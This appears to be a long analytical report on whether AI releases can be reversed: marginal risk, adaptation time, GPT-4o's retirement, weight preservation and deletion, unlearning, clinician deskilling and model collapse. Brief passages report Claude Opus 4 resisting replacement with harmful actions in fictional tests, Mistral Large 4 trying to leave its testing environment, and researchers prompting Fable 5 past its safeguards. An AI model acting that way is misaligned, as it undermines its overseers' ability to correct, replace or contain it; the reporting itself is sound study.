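Developers often defend a release by arguing that people could already do the same damage with existing models and tools. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what those models and tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this idea for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. In Commey's summary, they argue that the risk of an open model must be measured against its substitutes. OpenAI uses similar reasoning when it requires a risk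 to be "net new" before tracking it most closely.

The idea rules out some bad arguments for withholding. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if libraries already have books on the subject. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* objects that a series of releases can create a large risk even if each one adds only a little.

Suppose a regulator lets a developer publish a model if it would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by less than 1 percentage point, compared with the models already public. The chance starts at 2%. Ten developers publish one after another, and each release adds 0.9 points. Every release passes the test, but together they raise the chance to 11%, an increase of nine times the limit. The last model would have easily failed the test if it had been published first, when nothing similar was available.

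The regulator could instead measure every release against the original 2%. The second release would then fail, because it would bring the total increase to 1.8 points. This prevents the build-up, but if the regulator adopts the rule only by the tenth model, refusing that model would prevent just 0.9 points of risk, since the other nine would still be public, and the tenth might be the one the clinic most needed. A limit on the total increase each year would be a compromise, though someone would have to decide which developers could use that allowance.

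Two developers can also each use the other as an excuse. Suppose both plan to publish equally capable models next month, and either model alone would add 5 points. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing if the other goes ahead, so both could pass a test of marginal risk while together adding the full 5 points. The test's designers have to specify whether it counts only models that are already public or also expected ones.

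Small losses from withholding models add up in the same way. If ten developers each keep a model private because clinics would lose little without that one model, the clinics could end up with nothing better than a model several years old.

### Time to prepare

Even if others will eventually have a capability, a delay may give people time to prepare for it. Helen Toner called the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that controlling access becomes harder as capabilities get cheaper, so societies also need ways to avoid, withstand and recover from harmful use. AISI similarly describes the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones as a chance for defenders who can use the best closed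 models to prepare.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides some evidence that defenders can use the time well. It had early access to Mythos Preview and used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before any public release, according to *The Oracle's Gambit*. That was about ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6.

But a fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits. It did so for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A software company with a good development team therefore also needs to distribute its fixes quickly.

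Other defenders are much slower. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI-risk researcher Henry Papadatos points out that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, is more optimistic, arguing that a system that stops one attack can be used against millions more. Both may be right, because even if a defence works everywhere, each hospital still has to adopt it.

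A six-month delay may be long enough to fix a browser but not to replace every old scanner in a health service. It also helps only if people use the time. In July 2026 the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to pass flaws found with AI to the organisations that need to fix them. As Commey notes, the announcement gave no figures on how quickly organisations had fixed them. A developer that delays a release to give others time should therefore say who will use the time and what it expects them to finish.

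### Whether old models become harmless

A published model stays available, but newer ones soon surpass it. This is one reason to think the permanence of a release matters less each year. Attackers will mostly prefer newer models, and defenders will have fixed many of the flaws the old one could find.

The race in *The Oracle's Gambit* partly supports this argument, since defenders did better against an attacker with an older model. But with the attacker one model behind, the defender's score was still 72% as bad as when both sides had the newest one. Defenders also need to keep getting better models and using them. A hospital that has not updated its computers since 2026 may be as vulnerable to a 2026 model in 2031 as it was in 2026.

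The argument is weaker for dangers that defenders cannot patch. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, its instructions will still work after better models exist. Whether the model becomes less dangerous depends on vaccines, screening of DNA orders and other defences, which may not improve as fast as AI.

People can also make an old model more capable by training it further or connecting it to better tools, and cheaper hardware lets more people run it. An extortionist who could not afford 64 AI chips in 2026 might rent equivalent computing power for very little a few years later. So the danger from a published model could rise for some time before it fell, and a developer that tested the model only at release would miss the increase.

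### If open releases stop

The open-weight lag was measured while several companies kept publishing the weights of strong models, and they may not continue. GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, the open-weight models that featured most in the 2026 measurements, all come from Chinese companies, so China's proposed licensing rules could greatly reduce the supply. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through an API, although both companies have published the weights of many other models.

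However, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, whereas OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019. Commey also points to official support for open models in both the United States and China. The lag could therefore shrink or grow, or it could stop being much use as a measure if the remaining open developers fell too far behind to ever catch up.

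A change in the number of open developers could reverse a release decision. In the two-period example, if q fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the value of waiting would rise from −3.2 to 5.2, exceeding the value of 4 from publishing now. But if the model turned out to be safe, withholding it would also hurt the clinic more, because the clinic could no longer expect to get an equal model from somebody else.

A developer should therefore estimate q from what its rivals are preparing as well as from past lags, and be ready to revise the estimate. Commey suggests reopening a decision when new foreign weights appear, running costs fall sharply, people remove a model's safeguards, or defenders fail to deploy the protections they promised.

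## Retiring, storing and deleting models

Nobody can recall a model once it has been published, but one that stays on its developer's computers can disappear completely. This usually happens in stages, with different people losing access on different dates.

### From use to loss

Developers often remove an old model from their app first and from the API months later. They then have a file of weights that nobody runs, which they may keep, delete or lose.

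| What the developer does | Who loses what | What restoring it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the model from its app | Ordinary users lose the model, while programmers keep it | The developer switches it back on, perhaps within days |
| Removes it from the API | Software companies lose a working part of their products, customers lose versions they trained further, and outside researchers can no longer run it | The developer finds computers and staff to run it again |
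| Stores the weights without running them | The developer's own staff lose everyday use, and the software that runs the model goes out of date | Engineers get old software working on new computers |
| Deletes every copy of the weights | Everyone loses that particular model | Nothing restores it, though retraining could produce a similar one |
| Loses the training data and recipe as well | Everyone loses the chance of a close substitute | The developer collects new data and works out the method again |

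Some deletion can happen before a model is retired. A developer might have to delete some training data for legal reasons while the model is still popular. Nobody could then repeat the training run, even though the model still worked.

Retraining doesn't produce the same model because training involves a lot of chance. It starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order. Thousands of chips share the arithmetic, and the order in which they add numbers can vary slightly, which changes the rounding. Each adjustment to the weights depends on the previous ones, so these differences grow. A developer that had recorded every random choice, and still had identical chips and software, could in principle repeat a run exactly, but keeping the weights would be much easier.

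A retrained model could match the old one's test scores and still behave differently. Suppose each model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, but they have no wrong answers in common. On 200 questions, one model will be right and the other wrong. Most users would never notice the difference, but a company whose product relied on some of those answers would.

### GPT-4o's retirement

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any model except the original (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). In August 2025, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers only (The Decoder, 2026, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement (ITPro, *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*). OpenAI then gave 15 days' notice before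 removing the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. Campaigners disputed the percentage as a measure of demand. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a petition pointing out that free users could not choose GPT-4o and that ChatGPT had been switching other users to GPT-5 automatically. OpenAI gave businesses and universities longer to adjust, letting them keep GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks.

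Programmers could use GPT-4o for longer still, but only in old versions. OpenAI had updated the model in ChatGPT several times and offered the current version to programmers as chatgpt-4o-latest. It removed that version from the API on 17 February, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. OpenAI had planned to publish the improvements in a fixed, dated version, but Wu found in August 2026 that it had not done so. The newest fixed version was from November 2024, so the GPT-4o of 2025 was no longer available anywhere.

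OpenAI scheduled the original version of GPT-4o to end on 23 October 2026. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that OpenAI shut down old versions of GPT-4 and o1 on the same date. The last two versions of GPT-4o are due to end on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced this on 14 October, three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI also says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated computers to keep a model running after its shutdown date, so a large company might keep using a retired model that is no longer available to an individual user, such as a novelist.

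### What GPT-4o's users asked for

Wu studied Keep4o, the campaign to save the model, by collecting 61,846 public posts on X with its hashtag, written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu drew up categories and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort them. Of the posts, 57,419 were clear enough for it to classify.

About 40% of the classified posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and some gave two. Of the posts with a reason, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the way the model responded, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a shared history of working with it. Nearly half of the classified posts made a demand, most often for OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them (46%) or for access to the model (42%). Fewer than 4% asked for long-term preservation or for a way to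 run the model independently.

These are percentages of posts, and each account wrote nearly ten on average, so a few very active people may have heavily influenced the results. Users who switched happily to GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. The sorting also needs more checking. Wu has compared the model's choices of reasons with those of other language models and one person on 200 posts. Agreement on the main reasons ranged from 0.61 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Wu has not yet run the same checks on the demands.

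Campaigners for GPT-4o asked for less over time. 量子位 reports that by October 2026, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep the model available, while a petition asking for its weights under a research licence had 472 signatures. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of GPT-4o's March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. 量子位 says OpenAI has not responded.

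OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomy, and the coalition argued that publication would therefore be safe. Those ratings don't cover the psychological harm alleged in the lawsuits over GPT-4o. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that the campaign was evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. A promise not to delete the weights would avoid this dispute, since the model would be worth keeping even if nobody used it.

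### Software built on retired models

When a developer removes a model from its API, every program that calls the model by name stops getting answers. To study how programmers cope, Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for code changes that moved software off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and compared their dates with the shutdown dates. Two people read a sample of 300 changes and judged only 62% to be real migrations, so Kim adjusted his estimates to account for the false matches.

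He estimates that 82% of migrations came after the model had shut down. The two readers classed 40% of these late migrations as repairs to software in use, 45% as planned changes with no sign of a failure, and most of the rest as tidying up lists of models. Late repairs therefore made up about a third of all migrations. Some failures were hard to spot because the program hid the error, as when one that identified breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

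Longer notice may reduce late migrations. About 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late after 60 to 114 days' notice, compared with 13% of migrations from OpenAI's Assistants API after a year's notice. But the Assistants API is a single case, and programmers had to rewrite their code to leave it, which may have made them plan ahead. After six months' notice for one OpenAI model, 97% of migrations were late. Across the 13 retirements that Kim compared, the relationship between length of notice and lateness was moderate, and chance could explain it (p = 0.06).

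Most programmers in Kim's data switched models with little work. For a program that simply sent text to a model, the typical migration added six lines of code, and only 8% of migrations that named a new model moved to another company. But the data cover only people who migrated, so they leave out the cases in which retirement did lasting damage. Some programs may have stayed broken because their owners lost interest or could not make the new model work.

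### Customers' own versions

Migration was hardest for programs that used a fine-tuned model, one that a customer has trained further on its own examples. The typical change added 693 lines, although Kim found only 62 such cases. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, only the developer has the new weights, and the customer sends requests to the model as before.

OpenAI now shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model underneath. When it announced the retirement of two versions of GPT-3.5 in November 2023, however, it kept customers' fine-tuned versions of them running, and it scheduled the shutdown of fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models for October 2026. A developer can therefore retire a base model without ending its customers' fine-tuned versions, though keeping them running costs money.

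Customers cannot easily start again either, because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Existing customers can begin new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini stop working on 14 January. In a forum thread called *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer with such models asked whether the money spent on them would be wasted. The developer cannot recover that money but can probably reuse the training examples to fine-tune another company's model. If that model has open weights, no other company will be able to retire the fine-tuned version.

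### Research that nobody can repeat

Häggström, a critic of weight preservation, accepts that researchers need old models to measure how quickly AI is improving. Suppose researchers design a better test of medical reasoning in 2030 and want to know how much models have improved since 2024. Scores from 2024 come from older tests, so the researchers need to run the old models on the new one, which they can't do if those models no longer exist.

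Retirement also makes it harder to check published work. Wu's study used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts, and OpenAI plans to shut down that model in January 2027. Other researchers could still repeat the sorting with a different model to test whether the conclusions hold more generally. But if the results differed, they could not run the original model to find out why. Saved answers from a retired model only cover questions that someone asked while it was running.

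If the developer keeps the weights, it can reopen this research at any time. Until it does, outsiders are no better off than if it had deleted the weights.

### Anthropic's commitment

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep model weights for as long as it exists. From November 2025, this promise covers models the company uses heavily in-house as well as public ones. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to store a report with the weights.

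Anthropic gave four reasons. The first was that some users find a particular model especially useful or appealing, even after better ones appear. The second was that researchers can still learn from old models. The third was safety. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model with different values, and took harmful actions when the testers left it no other way to avoid replacement. Anthropic hopes that models will behave better if replacement is less final. The fourth and most speculative was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

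Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. In February it said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that paying users could keep using the model in its app and that programmers could apply for access. It also gave the model a newsletter, because Opus 3 had expressed interest in writing when Anthropic interviewed it. Anthropic acknowledged that an interview's setting can bias a model's answers, and it did not promise to do the same for other models.

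The main commitment therefore gives users no right to use any model. Anthropic says the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number, whereas storage is cheap. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

The commitment also lasts only as long as the company does. If Anthropic became insolvent, its administrators might sell the weights or stop paying for storage. No library or other outside body holds a copy, and Anthropic has not said it will let anyone check that the files still exist and work. Storing a copy with an outside custodian would protect the models if Anthropic failed, but it would also give thieves a second place to attack.

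Other large developers have promised less. OpenAI's published policy covers how much notice it gives before a shutdown, but not what happens to the weights afterwards. Google publishes the earliest possible shutdown date for each generally available model and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews. In Kim's comparison of the three companies, only Anthropic has committed to preserving retired weights. OpenAI and Google may well keep theirs too, but people outside the companies can't rely on it.

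### Whether storage helps the model

Anthropic's fourth reason raises the question of whether storing a model's weights would benefit the model, if it had interests. The philosopher Bradford Saad doubts that it would. In *Model weight preservation*, he asks what would have the interests. One candidate is a piece of hardware running the model. Another is a "thread", the series of machines that carry on a single conversation. When a developer retires a model, it ends every conversation and uses the hardware for something else. Storing the weights preserves neither the hardware's activity nor the thread.

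Saad compares weights to DNA. If somebody stored Saad's DNA after his death and later used it to create people who lived happy lives, Saad would not expect to wake up as one of them, and their happiness would not make up for anything he had suffered. Similarly, a future copy of a model might be a different individual from the one that served users in 2026.

One could reply that weights determine most of a model's psychology, including whatever it has in place of memories and character, while a person's DNA contains none of that person's memories. Saad answers that if somebody with exactly his genes and psychology lived in a distant galaxy, that person's survival would not amount to his own.

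But this answer is weaker than it looks, because the stranger in the other galaxy resembles Saad by coincidence, while a revived model would get its character from a copy of the original file. Many philosophers think this kind of causal link is part of what makes someone the same person from one day to the next. Saad considers a version of this view but finds only limited comfort in it, because copying produces many separate lines of descent and storing one file continues only one of them. He suggests keeping the file on the hardware that first held it, since all the other copies descend from that one.

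There is another reason to keep the weights, even if we can't yet tell whether a revived model would be the same individual. People may understand AI minds much better in 2050, and if they conclude that a revived model would be the same individual, they can act on that only if the weights still exist. Storage is cheap enough that even a small chance of this might justify keeping the weights, and little is lost if people conclude otherwise, provided the weights are harmless to keep.

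Saad supports Anthropic's commitment, mainly as a precedent. He thinks it may lead to more effective measures, and that avoiding irreversible acts is a good habit. He also recommends asking models what they would prefer. When he asked two Claude models, their answers favoured changing the weights over keeping them unchanged. Such answers are poor evidence of a real preference, because training shapes what a model writes about itself.

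### When a developer should delete a model

In *On model weight preservation*, the statistician Olle Häggström accepts that Anthropic's reasons for keeping model weights together make a considerable case, although he rejects the one about safety. He argues that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI system, they should never have built it. His main objection is that Anthropic made no exception for dangerous models. A company might find, after months of public use, that a model can design biological weapons. If it stored the weights, someone could steal them, or an AI system could copy them out. Häggström thinks keeping them might be unacceptably reckless, and that Anthropic should not have promised to do so.

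A reader replied that the company could keep the weights in a high-security building with no network connection, let safety researchers study them there, and set a date for deletion. Researchers might then learn how the dangerous ability arose, which could help them prevent it in the next model. Saad finds Häggström's concern fairly compelling and suggests that a commitment with an exception for safety would be more credible than an absolute one.

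Even good security leaves some risk of theft, which accumulates for as long as a model is stored. If thieves have a 1% chance of success each year, the chance of at least one theft in 30 years is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. The damage a thief could do with the model probably falls over that time as others develop the same ability, so theft is most harmful in the first year or two. A company that deleted a dangerous model ten years after that period would already have run most of the risk, and would still lose the model's research value. So if deletion is justified at all, it is probably justified early, once researchers have finished their most urgent work.

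A developer that keeps a retired model could also make it available again. Anthropic treats this as an advantage, and it is one for users who miss the model. Someone whose relative died after long conversations with GPT-4o might instead want it deleted, so that no future owner of OpenAI could put it back on sale. But deletion would destroy evidence that the person's lawyers might want experts to examine.

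### Models destroyed by order

Regulators have sometimes made companies delete models to protect people whose data the companies had misused. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, reached a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed using its users' photos.

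In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data its Kurbo app had collected from young children without their parents' consent. The next year the FTC settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the models built from them, and could not use facial recognition for security for five years.

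If a company trains a model on data that it collected or used illegally, deleting only the data would achieve little, because the company would keep what the model had learned. Models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, so people's information might still be exposed. The company would also keep a product it had gained by breaking the law, which might encourage other companies to do the same. Deletion of the model is meant to be irreversible, because a company that could restore it later would lose very little.

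These orders affected fairly specialised systems. If a regulator ordered the deletion of a general-purpose language model, millions of users and many software companies would also lose access to it, though they had done nothing wrong. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models could not override such an order.

A less drastic remedy is unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a model while keeping the rest. The only fully reliable way is to retrain the model without those data, which for a large model means repeating most of the original expense. Developers can make this cheaper by planning for it. For example, they might divide the data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. Removing one person's records would then require retraining only one of the 20. But language models trained on a twentieth of the text are usually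 considerably worse.

Other methods adjust the finished weights until the model stops producing the unwanted material. This takes much less computation, but training spreads the influence of one person's records across weights that also affect everything else. A strong adjustment can therefore damage unrelated abilities, and a weak one may hide the information without removing it. Researchers have often recovered supposedly forgotten material with a small amount of further training. Testers can show that a method has failed by getting the material out of the model, but the material may still be there even if they can't extract it.

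Whether unlearning is good enough depends on how much of the model came from the misused data. Deleting a facial recognition system trained mainly on photos that a company had no right to use destroys hardly anything of legitimate value. If one patient's records were a millionth of the text that trained a language model, deleting the model would protect that patient but take it away from everyone else who used it. The regulator might then accept unlearning, require the developer to block the patient's details from the model's answers, and forbid it to publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could try to recover the removed details.

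## Deployments that can be withdrawn only in part

A developer can withdraw access to a hosted model and restore it later, which is why people often call hosted deployment reversible. But much of what changed while the model was running stays changed after it is switched off. For example, a hospital that let its old software lapse doesn't get it back when the new service stops.

In the two-period example, hosted access was worth 16, assuming that it did no lasting harm. If a dangerous model still caused a harm of 40 after the developer shut it down, half the harm publication would have caused, hosting would be worth 16 − 0.2 × 40 = 8, no better than waiting.

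### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems. Three days later, a US government export order led Anthropic to disable both versions for everyone, because it couldn't check its users' nationality.

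The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to a statement from Anthropic that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the next day. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, but the company's other models kept running.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5, despite its safeguards, to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has a great deal at stake, but if its account is correct, the suspension removed very little that an attacker could not have got elsewhere.

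The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services. Anthropic could only tell customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft that their access would return as quickly as possible. It was also still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for other partners, including foreign ones.

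Anthropic also added a new classifier to the restored service, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and passed them to an older model. A programmer who had liked Fable 5 on 11 June might have found it more irritating in July. Anthropic can undo that loss for everyone by continuing to refine the classifier.

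This was close to the best case for reversibility. The model had been public for three days, so few customers can have built much around it, and the suspension lasted less than three weeks. Some effects may still outlast the suspension. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check AI users' nationality. A company that set up such checks because of the June order might keep them after the government lifted it.

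### Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral offered a preview of its Large 4 model through an API on 6 October 2026, before publishing the weights. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that Mistral planned to publish them on 27 October, after cybersecurity experts and government authorities had tested a version with fewer safety restrictions. Mistral released the weights on 29 October, within the month it had promised, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that Mistral said testing with governments and corporate users had helped it improve the model between the preview and the release.

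For 23 days, Mistral could have corrected the model for everyone or withdrawn it. It is harder to judge how free the company was to do so, because it had announced the date before the testers had finished, and missing such a date disappoints customers and investors. Mistral was also still training the model during the preview and expected large and rapid improvements, according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, so someone who tested it in the first week could have missed an ability it gained in the third.

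Mistral's own tests found that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, though the company admits that the model could make real attacks easier. During the preview, Mistral could block the accounts of people who got past the refusals. Now anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told reporters that once the model is out, "it’s impossible to contain access". This also protects the model's users from what happened to Fable 5's customers in June.

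A developer can also lose the ability to withdraw a system without publishing anything. Stock said that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that Mistral had expected this and was able to prevent it. If somebody set up an agent that no person or company could stop, it might keep running after the developer switched off its own service. Even when people can stop an agent, doing so does not undo the messages it has sent or the money it has spent.

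### Loss of skill

People who work with AI may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on the software was active only on some days, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

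Before the doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Inexperience can't explain the fall, because each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. With the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, no better than before they began using it.

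But other changes that winter could also have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thought that differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after the statistical adjustment. The fall was also largest in the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

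In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost clinical skill.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the study can't show whether their skill would have come back if the centres had stopped using it. A Norwegian trial came closer to testing withdrawal. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

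| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain in the last phase nearly disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the software is gone.

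This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors had also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Everybody in both studies had first learned to work unaided, since even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies. A doctor who trains with AI from the first day has no earlier skill to recover, so a hospital that lost its AI would have to teach that doctor from the beginning.

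### Contracts, staff and procedures

An organisation can depend on a supplier even if all its staff remain competent. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works on control over AI, uses "retained option value" to mean how far an institution can still change course in practice after committing resources. The institution might modify the system, move to another supplier, return to a simpler process, or drop the AI and keep the underlying service. Unlike quasi-option value, the term describes an institution's position and has no formula.

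A customer leaving a cloud supplier, for example, may have to rewrite its applications for a different API, transfer large amounts of data, replace its login and monitoring services, rebuild its fine-tuned models and retrain its staff. The programs in Kim's study that only sent text to a model needed few of these changes. A tax office that had connected a model to its case files, staff accounts and appeals procedure would need most of the changes on Tran's list.

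A replacement system is also useless if nobody is responsible for deciding whether to switch. Tran imagines two hospitals. In the first, an oversight committee can order the AI system's suspension, but the hospital has no safe way to carry on without it. In the second, switching to another system would be technically easy, but no one has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint about the current one. Both hospitals are stuck with the system they have, and a second supplier would help only the first.

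Tran therefore asks for evidence that an exit works, such as a tested migration, a funded continuity plan, and staff who still have the expertise. A list of other vendors or a clause allowing the customer to end the contract is weaker evidence. A domestic supplier isn't necessarily easier to leave than a foreign one.

No one knows how many institutions could pass such a test. Tran compares national statistics from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and finds that they mostly do not measure whether exit is feasible. The review uses hand-picked sources and offers a way to investigate dependence, but does not estimate how common it is.

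### Machine-written text in training data

Text written by a model stays on the web after the developer retires the model, and other developers may collect it to train new ones. Unlike distillation, this can happen without anyone intending it.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that training models on text generated by earlier models could ruin the later ones, an outcome they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, because each model generated slightly less of it than its training data contained. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in the training data, the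 damage was minor.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that nobody deletes the old web each time a new model appears. They analysed a simple statistical model, linear regression, in which each generation learns from data labelled by earlier ones. If the new data replace the old, the error after n generations is n times the error after one. If the new data join the old, the error is multiplied by

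1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations the error is therefore 10 times as large in one case and 1.55 times in the other. Their experiments with small language models and image generators followed the same pattern.

This model keeps the original data and adds to them with every generation, so the result is less comforting if human writing becomes a shrinking share of what developers can collect. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), again for a form of regression, that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. In practice, developers filter the text they collect and deliberately generate some of their own, as Microsoft did for much of the training data of its Phi-4 model. Language models have continued to improve since 2024, and the collapse that Shumailov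 and colleagues produced in the laboratory now seems unlikely to happen to developers who choose their data carefully.

The loss of text known to be human-written is smaller but harder to reverse. Nobody can collect all the machine-written text on the web or reliably label it, even if the models that produced it are withdrawn. Developers can use copies of the web made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but those contain nothing about later events. A linguist who wants to know how people wrote in 2027 will have trouble finding a sample that is certainly human. The problem may be worst for speakers of languages with little text online, because a few thousand machine-translated pages could outnumber everything native speakers have posted.

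### Hysteresis

Scientists call it hysteresis when removing a cause does not restore the earlier state. For example, fertiliser run-off can turn a clear lake murky. The lake may stay murky even if farmers then cut the run-off to a level at which the water used to be clear, because the plants that kept it clear have died.

Costs can produce the same effect in an organisation. Suppose the tax office spends $10 million a year deciding cases by hand. Installing an AI system would cost $2 million, and going back would cost $5 million once all the caseworkers had left. The office plans five years ahead, so it will install the system if running it costs less than $9.6 million a year, because the savings over five years then cover the $2 million. Once the caseworkers have left, it will go back to deciding cases by hand only if the running cost rises above $11 million a year. So if the supplier charges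 $9 million a year at first and later $10.5 million, the office will keep a system that it would never have bought at the second price.

The cost of going back depends on how long the office has used the system. Suppose the office moves its 100 caseworkers to other jobs in the building, each year 15% of those still there leave, and hiring and training a replacement costs $50,000.

| Years since the change | Old caseworkers still there | Cost of going back | Running cost above which the office would go back |
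|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | $0.75 million | $10.15 million a year |
| 3 | 61 | $1.9 million | $10.39 million a year |
| 5 | 44 | $2.8 million | $10.56 million a year |
| 10 | 20 | $4.0 million | $10.80 million a year |

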